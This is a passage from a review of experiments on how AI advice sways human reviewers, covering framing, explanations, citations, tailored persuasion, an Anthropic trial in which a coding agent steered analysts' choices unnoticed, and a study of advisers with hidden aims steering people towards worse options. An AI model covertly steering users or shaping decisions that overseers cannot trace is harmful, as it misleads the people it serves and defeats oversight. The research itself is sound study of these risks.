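A summary can also influence a decision through what it leaves out. The philosophical paper *Owning Decisions* argues that descriptive systems do not provide neutral information, because they can favour some goals and values over others. Mastrianni and colleagues compared providers' decisions with and without a summary, so their experiment cannot show how much a different selection of facts would have changed those decisions. Testing that would require giving different reviewers accurate summaries of the same case that emphasise different facts.

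*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that describing the same probabilities to a language model as gains or as losses mainly changed whether it committed to a definite recommendation. People also rated the responses to the loss version as more directive. If two caseworkers phrase the same question differently, one could therefore get an instruction while the other gets a description, and they may not know beforehand which they will receive.

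### Explanations

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help reviewers catch an AI's mistakes. They had 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone, and the others saw output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats.

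| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it and its explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% (first diagnosis) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

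Seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning does not seem to have helped radiologists notice its errors, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps physicians judge whether the model is right. Radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated GPT-4's mistakes about as often as those who saw one diagnosis with almost no explanation (30% and 31%). Part of the advantage of the group that saw the reasoning probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step.

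The 80% figure for the lists is surprising because a list of alternatives is supposed to encourage doctors to consider more than one diagnosis. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those the right diagnosis appeared lower on the list. The researchers suggest that a list of five makes people less likely to think of other diagnoses. However, the figure includes radiologists who would have made the same mistake without the advice, and the advice in each format was wrong on a different handful of cases.

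The researchers also looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Radiologists were then correct 90% of the time with one diagnosis, 96% with the list and 94% with the step-by-step reasoning, compared with 78% without AI, so the reasoning no longer had an advantage over the list. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference, and the reasoning still came out ahead in a statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's errors. Twenty cases are too few for either analysis to establish whether the reasoning itself helped or the answers that came with it were just more accurate. A hospital choosing a format may not need to know, because it would get the more accurate answers along with the reasoning.

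In other experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept an answer without making them better at judging it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes work by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations raised people's confidence in a language model's answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Inconsistencies in an explanation reduced reliance on wrong answers, presumably by giving readers a reason to doubt them.

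### Citations

A citation should make advice easier to check than an explanation does, because the reader can compare the answer with its source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how physicians use citations. They built a system that searches medical texts and has a language model answer from the passages it finds. Forty-six physicians who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own.

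Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 physicians improving and only one getting worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. (The counts imply that the AI was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases. In the other six, it had given the same right answer as the physician, so the physician did not lose the right answer by following the AI.)

The next table covers the cases where either the physician or the AI was right at first, but not both. Its two results columns correspond to relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

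| Physician's rating of the citations | Switched to the AI's right answer | Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported the AI, but in only 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The groups are small, but the gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Physicians' threshold for accepting the AI's answer was much lower when they perceived support (the signal-detection criterion c was about −0.6, compared with +0.9 without it).

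This does not prove that the citations caused the physicians to switch. The researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations, and no group saw the AI's answers without citations. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have been more willing to say that a passage supported it. The questions where a wrong answer looked well supported may also have been harder.

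The physicians were not necessarily too trusting, either. Among the 144 disagreements in the table's first row, the AI was right in 121, or 84%. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 101, or 70%, so they would have done better by accepting the AI's answer whenever it seemed to have support. They could not have known this, because nobody told them how accurate the AI was. But a hospital that relies on physicians to catch the AI's errors would be concerned that these physicians gave up 17 right answers for wrong advice, and that in 15 of those cases they believed a source backed the AI.

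Randomised experiments show more directly that citations raise trust, though in members of the public rather than physicians. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-generated search results to 4,927 American adults. Adding references raised participants' trust in the results and their willingness to share them, and the increase was about the same when the references were broken or invented. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, likewise found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. Participants who checked the citations reported less trust, but people may also be more likely to check answers they already doubt.

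Citations can help when it is easy for readers to see whether a source supports the claim. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that linked claims about data to the steps and results of the analysis behind them. Participants tended to rate wrong claims as less accurate when given these citations than when given computer code or no explanation.

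The physicians had also read their sources, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and were still misled. A likely reason is that a medical passage is harder to check a claim against than a result that plainly differs from the claim. The passage can be accurate and about the right disease without showing which treatment a particular patient needs.

### Stated confidence

A model can present the same answer as certain or doubtful. In one experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. The difference was small, between 0.2 and 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and explanations had no effect on confidence. If the AI was also more certain about easier questions, people might have felt more confident about those anyway.

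*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a language model can make people rely less on its answer by expressing uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure". But Li and Aral found that simply drawing attention to a model's confidence can lower trust. When they highlighted parts of an answer in colour to show where the model was more or less certain, people were less willing to trust and share the answer, whether the confidence shown was high or low.

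Wording can make people more cautious about a language model's advice without helping them judge when to trust it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities in images with a language model's help. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each method reduced reliance on wrong answers in at least some versions of the task, but they generally did not help people to rely on the model when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Some groups became more confident after relying on the model when they shouldn't have, or after not relying on it when they should have.

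A statement of doubt can help reviewers pick out bad answers only if the model expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong. Otherwise, people may respond to confidence that is unrelated to accuracy, as they did in the moving-dots experiment.

### Advice tailored to the reader

A language model can also adapt its argument to the person reading it. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. They used real market data but hid the companies' names, and chose companies that a sensible investor could rank in any order. They assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for, regardless of what the participant thought.

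The AI used the same evidence and sequence of arguments with everyone, but the researchers varied two other features. For half the participants, it matched its style to their personality, for example by being more enthusiastic with extraverts. Independently, for half the participants, it tied its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job, age, income and values. For example, it might tell someone who valued security that they would rather own something that lasts.

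Tying the arguments to people's lives raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. Rahman and colleagues also measured how far participants moved towards the AI's ranking, by adding up how many places each company would have to move for the two rankings to match. Both groups started an average of about 2.6 places from the AI's ranking. Participants who read tailored arguments moved 1.48 places closer (roughly 56% of the distance), and the others moved 0.98 places closer (roughly 37%). Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

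It is less clear from the experiment whether the tailored arguments persuaded people. Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to invest in each company. After the conversation, their rating of the company the AI favoured rose by 17.5 points with tailored arguments and by 16.0 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Tailoring may have changed the order of companies that people rated almost equally, without much effect on how attractive they found each one. Such a change could still decide the outcome when a reviewer has to rank applicants or patients.

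Participants did not rate the tailored AI as more correct, intelligent or trustworthy, but they did report that it influenced their decision more (5.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.5). The researchers asked about influence only after the second ranking, and people who had just changed their ranking had an obvious reason to say that the AI had influenced them. The answers therefore do not show that participants noticed the influence while they were deciding.

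Participants who initially disagreed more with the AI moved further towards it, but rated its ranking as less correct. Because no ranking was right or wrong, the experiment cannot show whether tailoring made the decisions worse.

### Separating the wording from the answer

Moral advice is a useful test of whether reasons matter, because people cannot look up the right answer. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Before answering, some participants heard the answers of a supposed AI, which were recordings in a synthetic voice. Others heard the AI's answers with a sentence or two of reasons, and others heard the answers of six people secretly working for the researchers. In 12 of the dilemmas, these answers went against what most people consider right.

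The researchers report that the AI that gave reasons influenced participants significantly more than the one that didn't, and about as much as the group of people did. In the human group, 56% of the answers participants said aloud differed from the ones they wrote privately, compared with less than 3% in either AI group. Participants seem to have gone along with the group in public while keeping their own opinion, but those who agreed with the AI also agreed with it in private.

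The main result warrants caution because the paper's account of its conformity score is confusing. The paper defines the score as the distance from reference answers derived from people who received no advice, but treats a smaller distance as more conformity. A smaller distance would normally suggest resistance to the advice.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that giving reasons for advice had no benefit in a larger experiment with a simpler measure. They asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Before answering, participants read advice from the chatbot ChatGPT either for or against pushing the stranger. The researchers removed the argument from half of the texts and attributed half of the texts to a human moral adviser.

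| Supposed source and form of advice | Thought pushing was right after advice to push | Thought pushing was right after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

Reversing the answer changed the share of people who approved of pushing by 43 to 59 percentage points. Adding or removing the argument changed it by at most seven points, and none of those differences was statistically significant. But among people who followed ChatGPT's advice, those who had read its argument rated the advice as more plausible than those who had read only its conclusion (4.3 versus 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 6).

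Both experiments' findings may be correct. Krügel and colleagues used a single dilemma on which thoughtful people disagree, so an answer without reasons may have been enough for someone who wanted help. Venerina and colleagues' participants repeatedly heard answers that most people would reject. In interviews, some who heard no reasons dismissed the AI as a soulless machine or thought its training was incomplete. Reasons may matter more when an answer would otherwise look like a mistake.

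Simply having an answer available can also have a large effect. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, access to AI made people less willing to admit that they did not know. In some of the experiments, it also led them to answer more questions but get fewer right, and to report much more confidence. The researchers suggest that a fluent answer makes people feel they know enough to respond. But comparing people with and without AI cannot show whether the fluency influenced them or whether they would have accepted a one-word answer just as readily.

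More persuasive wording does not always change decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking with a chatbot, after talking with another person, or without advice. The chatbots gave more facts and justified their recommendations more often than the human advisers did, and participants found the chatbots more convincing and trustworthy. Donation decisions did not differ between the three groups.

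The hotline and investment experiments therefore provide the best evidence that wording can change decisions when the AI's underlying judgement stays the same. In both, the wording also changed the content of the advice by telling people what action to take or how the choice related to their own lives. The evidence on explanations and citations in medicine is less clear, because better explanations came with better answers and physicians judged the citations for themselves. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would separate these effects by presenting right and wrong answers with sources that support them, sources that only match the topic, sources that contradict them, or no sources.

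## Influence through the earlier steps of an analysis, and what experts notice of it

In the experiments so far, the AI advised reviewers on the decision they were about to make. An AI can also influence a decision by shaping the work that leads up to it. Suppose an official will extend a job-training scheme if it raises people's earnings by at least 5%. An AI system helps to analyse the data and suggests measuring earnings one year after the course. The estimate is 7%, so the official extends the scheme. The official may have considered that estimate carefully and never asked the AI to assess the scheme. But if the AI had suggested measuring earnings after three years, the estimate would have been 3% and the official would have ended the scheme.

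An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing and running code. People usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, as Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested this assumption in a randomised trial, which Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

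### Four choices and a recommendation

The trial's 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with whether one thing caused another. They used the coding agent Claude Code to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had joined an advisory service, and the board had to decide whether to roll the service out to all farms or discontinue it. The board wanted to see productivity rise by about 3% to 4% but did not define productivity.

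Participants therefore had to make four choices before they could estimate the service's effect, and each choice had two defensible options. For each participant, a separate coin flip for each choice determined which option the agent would favour, and a fifth determined which final recommendation it would favour. In hidden instructions, the researchers told the agent to treat the favoured option as its own view and make the best honest case for it. They forbade the agent to invent data or conceal results, but allowed it to change its position if the data clearly contradicted that position. Participants did not know about the coin flips.

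The table shows the four choices and how often participants went with the agent, using figures from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

| Choice | The two options | Participants who chose the option the agent favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or in proportion to its production | 90% |
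| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time, or compare levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Only the farms that joined, or the full membership | 81% |

Measures such as relative AI reliance depend on whether the AI was right or wrong, so they can't be used here, where neither option was wrong. The coin flip provides another benchmark, because participants would have chosen the agent's favoured option about 50% of the time if the agent had no influence. They chose it 86% of the time.

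The researchers mainly measured how much more often participants chose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. On average, they chose it about 86% of the time in the first case and 14% in the second, a difference of 72 percentage points. If the agent never pushed anyone towards the option it didn't favour, 72% of the choices would have gone the other way had the coin landed differently. Participants would have made the remaining 28% regardless, and about half of those happened to match the agent's view, which accounts for the other 14 points of the 86%.

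Because the trial had only 50 participants, the effect could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 83 points, but even 60 points is large. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, reports that the researchers published their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Researchers normally register a plan before collecting data, so that early results cannot influence their choice of analyses. The delay is a reason to be cautious about the trial's smaller effects, but it could hardly have produced the 72-point effect.

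### When participants had already taken a position

In 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position. The researchers think many participants had no opinion at that point, so the agent may often have given them a first opinion rather than changed an existing one.

In 38 cases, participants stated a preference before the agent did. When the agent then argued for the other option, they switched 60% of the time. When it agreed with them, they switched 6% of the time, a rough measure of how often people changed their minds for other reasons. The researchers estimate that the agent's disagreement raised the switching rate by 53 percentage points.

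One of these analysts had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code for the plan but argued for a different option on two of the decisions. The analyst replied in one line, agreeing to use the agent's recommendation.

This response is much larger than in the experiments on numerical estimates, where people typically moved about a third of the way towards the advice. But the comparison is loose, because a choice between two methods has no midpoint. Participants may also have only slightly preferred their original option. An analyst has little to lose by switching between two defensible methods if the agent will do the extra work, whereas someone estimating a number usually believes one answer is closer to the truth.

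### How one choice can reverse the recommendation

In this invented example, whether the advisory service passes the board's test depends only on which productivity measure is chosen. A farm that does not use the service grows 10 tonnes of crops per hectare at an operating cost of $1,000. With the service, the farmer uses more fertiliser, so the yield rises to 10.6 tonnes and the cost to $1,050.

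| Measure | Without the service | With the service | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnes per hectare | 10.0 | 10.6 | +6% |
| Tonnes per $1,000 of operating cost | 10.0 | 10.1 | +1% |

The board wants a rise of 3% to 4%. An analyst who uses yield per hectare will recommend rolling out the service, and one who uses yield per dollar will recommend ending it. Neither is mistaken, because the first measure suits a board that wants to grow more on its land, and the second suits one that wants farmers to get more for their money. An agent that persuades an analyst to use one of these measures largely determines the recommendation without saying anything about the service.

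The other choices can have similar effects. Suppose the 40% of members that joined gained 6%, but the rest would gain only 2%. The average gain across all members would be 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 2% = 3.6%, which is within the board's range instead of clearly above it. Weighting matters if small farms benefit more. If a farm producing 100 tonnes gains 10% and a farm producing 900 tonnes gains 2%, the average gain is 6% when both farms count equally, but 2.8% when they are weighted by production.

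The method of comparison matters if the farms that joined were already more productive. Suppose they now produce 8% more than the others, but produced 5% more before the service began. Comparing changes over time (difference-in-differences) gives a gain of about 3%, while comparing current levels gives 8% unless the statistical adjustment accounts for the earlier gap. According to 新智元, each of the four choices could move the estimate by several percentage points in the trial's data.

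### The effect on the final recommendation

The agent's view of the recommendation itself had less influence than its views on the earlier choices, probably because participants' estimates had already largely determined what they would recommend. When the agent favoured a roll-out, 54% of participants recommended one, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing the service. The estimated effect was 17 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also tested whether the agent led people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, such as a roll-out after finding a gain of only 1%. That effect was 23 points and also not significant. A trial of 50 people could easily miss effects of this size, so these results do not show that participants judged the recommendation independently.

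In a further analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues predicted each participant's recommendation from the coin flips for the four earlier choices. Their predictions were right for 82% of the participants who recommended either a roll-out or discontinuation, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Participants' opinions could not have affected the coin flips, so the link between the flips and the recommendations must be due either to the agent's influence or to chance.

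The 82% is a rough figure, however. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and it left out anyone who recommended something else, such as a further trial year. The published percentages imply that this excluded about a quarter of the participants, which would leave about 38. Predictions based on the coin flips would have been right for about 31 of them, compared with about 23 for always guessing the more common answer.

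An override log that recorded only the final recommendation would not reveal this influence. If the agent favours discontinuing the service and the analyst recommends a roll-out, the log records an override. But the analyst may have recommended the roll-out because of an estimated 6% gain in yield per hectare, and chosen that measure because the agent argued for it. In that case, the agent helped to produce the override. Asking the analyst to think harder about the final recommendation would not remove this residual influence.

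### Persuaded, or just going along

The trial's results cannot show which participants found the agent's arguments convincing and which went along with it to get the job done. In 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which suggests that going along was common. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. According to KIberblick, Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option".

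It is also debatable whether this was automation bias. The participants heard a sound argument from a capable assistant and had no reason to suspect that a coin flip had determined which option it argued for. Accepting the argument was reasonable if both options were defensible. The greater concern is that nobody had considered which option suited the board. An analyst who follows the agent on all four choices makes no technical error, but the recommendation may depend on preferences that neither the analyst nor the board would have chosen on reflection.

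The set-up probably made participants easier to influence than many professionals would be at work. They knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and the cooperative was fictional. An agricultural economist might have firm views on how to measure productivity, and could ask the board what it meant. About two-thirds of the participants had an advanced degree or at least six years in the field, but nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. The researchers found no reliable sign that experience, education or trust in AI changed the effect, according to another Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). With 50 people, the study could have missed all but large differences.

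### What the agent does without instructions

In ordinary use, nobody tells the agent which option to favour, so it might argue less one-sidedly than it did in the trial, but it would still have preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it any views, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

Independent analysts could seem to agree more than they do if their AI agents share a preference. Suppose ten teams analyse the same question and, working alone, five would choose each of two measures. Anyone comparing their reports would see that the answer depends on the measure. Now suppose all ten use an agent with the same preference and as much influence as the agent in the trial. On average, 8.6 of the ten teams would use the same measure. Readers might take this for a consensus among experts, although it would mostly reflect one model's preference. The researchers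 warn of such false consensus, including in AI safety research.

*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared coding agents with human researchers who had analysed the same question about immigration. The humans' estimates shifted towards their own attitudes. When the experimenters gave two agents an anti-immigration view, the agents' estimates barely changed. This is an advantage if we worry about researchers finding what they want to find, but it also means that different users may get much the same analysis from an agent even if they tell it their views.

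It is uncertain how often an agent gets to make such choices at work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using an AI model to classify who made each decision. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write. Choosing a measure of productivity is a planning decision, but an agent can influence a decision that is classified as the person's. The trial's participants also made their own choices in that sense, after hearing the agent's case. Other choices could fall under execution. An agent that writes the code to average results across farms has to weight them somehow, and the user may never notice that there was a choice.

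### Fewer mistakes with the agent

The trial also gives a reason to keep using such agents. Besides the 50 participants who used the agent, 11 chose to do the analysis without AI. Reviewers who did not know which analyses had used AI found serious flaws in the method or code of six of those 11 analyses (55%), but in only three of the 50 done with the agent (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent.

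The gap in flaws is too large to be due to chance, but the agent may not account for all of it. The 11 people chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill, motivation or familiarity with current tools. To measure how much the agent reduced flaws, the researchers would have had to assign access to it at random.

Another study suggests that the benefit depends on how people use the agent. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, but got less done. These results are compatible with the trial, because an agent could reduce serious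 mistakes on average and still increase them among people who check its work least. People may also have delegated more because they knew less, in which case they might have made as many mistakes alone.

Checking for mistakes does not detect the kind of influence the trial measured. A reviewer could confirm that the code is correct and the calculations are valid, and still not notice that the result depends on a choice the analyst hardly considered. The data scientist Stephen Turner makes this point in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026). He says that before putting his name to an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the research question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. This check is more useful than rerunning the code because it would reveal that the estimate falls from 6% to 1% when the measure changes.

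### What participants said afterwards

After the task, when participants could no longer see their conversation with the agent, the researchers asked them why they had chosen each option over the alternative. Participants remembered most of their choices accurately. When explaining them, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

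52% of participants also rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, including 35% who considered it mostly or entirely their own. Participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (willing to stake their professional reputation on it). Those who had gone with the agent on all four choices averaged 71, and those who had resisted at least once averaged 73. No participant suspected that someone had assigned the agent's views.

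These answers do not prove that participants were unaware of the agent's influence. The researchers asked why they preferred one option, and an argument properly answers that question even if the participant doesn't say where it came from. Someone who learned from a textbook why difference-in-differences is useful would probably give the reason without mentioning the textbook. Some participants might also have made the same arguments without the agent, since people who use a standard method know the case for it. The near-verbatim repetitions are better evidence that the agent was the source.

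The ownership ratings are also open to interpretation. Almost half of the participants did not consider the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Those who did may have been right that the final judgement was theirs, because they had to decide what the estimate meant for the board, and the agent's direct effect on that decision was fairly small. But they may have overlooked how much the agent had shaped the estimate itself.

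Written justifications are therefore a poor way to detect an AI's influence. A supervisor who read these participants' explanations would have found relevant technical reasons, usually with no sign of where they came from. Requiring analysts to disclose their use of AI would not solve this problem. Turner argues that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of how much it influenced them. All 50 participants could have truthfully disclosed that they used an agent to write code, and the supervisor would still not know which of their choices would have been different if the coin had landed the other way.

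### Estate agents who denied using the price

Experts failed to acknowledge outside influences long before they had AI. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents and undergraduates value property after seeing a listing price that the researchers had altered. The neuroscience news site The Transmitter reports that the agents, who had an average of seven to nine years' experience, anchored on the price as heavily as the students did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

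This is stronger evidence than the silence of Anthropic's participants, because the estate agents explicitly denied the influence. Some of them may have known that the price affected them but been reluctant to say so, since estate agents are supposed to value a property on its merits and, unlike the students, they had a professional reputation to protect. Whether or not the denials were sincere, asking the professionals would have given a less accurate picture than asking the students, although the price influenced both groups about equally.

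A listing price is also evidence of a property's value, since the seller usually has some idea of what it is worth. The estate agents may have been right to take it into account and wrong only in thinking that they had not. An institution that relies on its experts to report what influenced them needs to worry about this kind of error even when the influence was reasonable.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

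Anthropic's agent argued honestly for defensible options. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues instead tested advisers that were not working in the user's interest, in an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of the research, *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people considered hypothetical financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, and the researchers had designed one to be the best.

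Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser. One adviser was neutral, while two had the hidden aim of steering people towards a worse option. The advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds that someone would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight. The share of people who preferred one rose by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and up to 20 in the emotional ones. (All of the advisers had a profile of the participant's personality, so the experiment does not show how much they would influence a stranger.)

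Most people still found these advisers helpful.

| Decisions | Called the neutral adviser helpful | Called the two advisers with a hidden aim helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 97.5% | 86.8% and 78.9% |
| Emotional | 87.2% | 86.5% and 75.6% |

Some participants said, without being asked, that the adviser might have an ulterior motive. For financial decisions, participants rated the advisers with a hidden aim clearly lower than the neutral one. They could also have noticed that an adviser favoured one option and still called it helpful, because it may have given useful information about the others. But for emotional decisions, they rated one of the advisers with a hidden aim almost exactly the same as the neutral one.

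The decisions were hypothetical, and the participants were not professionals reviewing cases in their own field. A doctor might recognise a poor treatment more easily than a member of the public recognises a poor fitness tracker. Even so, the results are a problem for hospitals that judge an AI adviser by surveying the clinicians who use it, because 87% of participants called the adviser helpful both when it was neutral and when it was working against them.

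## Why reviewers accept, resist or over-correct

Suppose a caseworker would normally refuse a particular benefit claim. An AI system also recommends refusal, but the caseworker's manager has been complaining that staff accept whatever the system says. To avoid seeming to do the same, the caseworker finds a reason to approve the claim. The log records an override, but Wang and Baiocchi call this kind of decision contrarian, because the caseworker would have refused the claim without the AI's recommendation.

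People give too little weight to good advice from anyone, a bias called egocentric discounting, so a low weight of advice doesn't show that they distrust machines. To test for distrust, researchers have to present the same advice as coming from a machine in some cases and from a person in others.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine. The psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey popularized the term in 2015. In their experiments, people chose whether their earnings would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example forecasts of how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even though it made smaller errors than the human. Seeing the human make mistakes did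 not put people off in the same way.

In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. People gave the same numerical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than from other people. National security professionals were an exception, giving the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did and making less accurate forecasts as a result.

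The two sets of results are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion among people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes, whereas most of Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen it perform. The alternatives to the algorithm also differed. People may trust an algorithm more than a stranger but less than themselves, and Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that the type of task and the level of automation also indicate whether aversion or automation bias is likely to dominate.

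Aversion and automation bias are not opposite ends of a scale, because the same reviewer can refuse good advice and accept bad advice. The surgeons shown cutting overlays, for example, accepted 61% of the wrong ones and refused 23% of the correct ones. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares members of the United States Military Academy with the general public, concludes that the two problems may need separate remedies because reducing one does not automatically reduce the other.

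Labelling advice as coming from a language model sometimes makes little difference to its influence. In Krügel and colleagues' experiment on the trolley problem, advice attributed to ChatGPT swayed people only somewhat less than advice attributed to a human. People can also prefer an adviser without being more influenced by it. Maier and colleagues' participants found chatbots more convincing than human advisers, but their donation decisions were no different.

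### Effort and attitudes

Disagreeing with an AI often takes more work than agreeing. A doctor who rejects a suggested diagnosis may have to type a reason, and a clerk who rejects a figure may have to find the right one. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested how this affects reviewers in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Some only had to mark each figure correct or incorrect, while others also had to enter the right value for any figure they marked incorrect.

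The workers who had to enter the right value rejected fewer of the AI's figures. They therefore accepted more of its mistakes, as the researchers had predicted, but they also rejected fewer figures that were right. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for the workers' characteristics. In signal detection theory terms, the extra work seems to have raised the threshold for rejecting the AI's figures without making workers worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. Some workers may also have looked for the right value and found that the AI's figure was already correct.

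Whether this is a problem depends on how much harm each of the two errors does. A company that wants every mistake caught should make mistakes easy to report. If the AI is usually right, a little extra work might prevent more errors than it causes.

Workers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographic factors such as age or sex. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered questions about their views on AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more of the AI's mistakes and were less accurate. Beck and colleagues conclude that people who are sceptical of AI make better reviewers, but the design of the test favoured sceptics. The researchers scored workers on seven of the ten figures, and four of those seven were wrong. Anyone inclined to reject the AI's figures would do well on this test, even if they weren't especially good at spotting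 mistakes.

The next table shows two invented reviewers. The sceptic catches more mistakes than the enthusiast, but also rejects more right answers.

| | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Accuracy if the AI is wrong in 4 of 7 cases | Accuracy if the AI is wrong in 1 of 10 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 75% | 35% | 71% | 66% |
| Enthusiast | 60% | 25% | 66% | 74% |

The sceptic is more accurate on a test like Beck and colleagues', but less accurate with an AI that is right 90% of the time. The real sceptics rejected more correct figures than the other workers, so their advantage might also disappear with a more accurate AI.

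Two other changes had no clear effect. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers did not improve accuracy, perhaps because the bonus was only £0.75 or because workers were already trying hard. It also made no difference whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong. Nobody told the workers which figures were wrong, and many of them may not have noticed. That may be why this result seems to conflict with the finding that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

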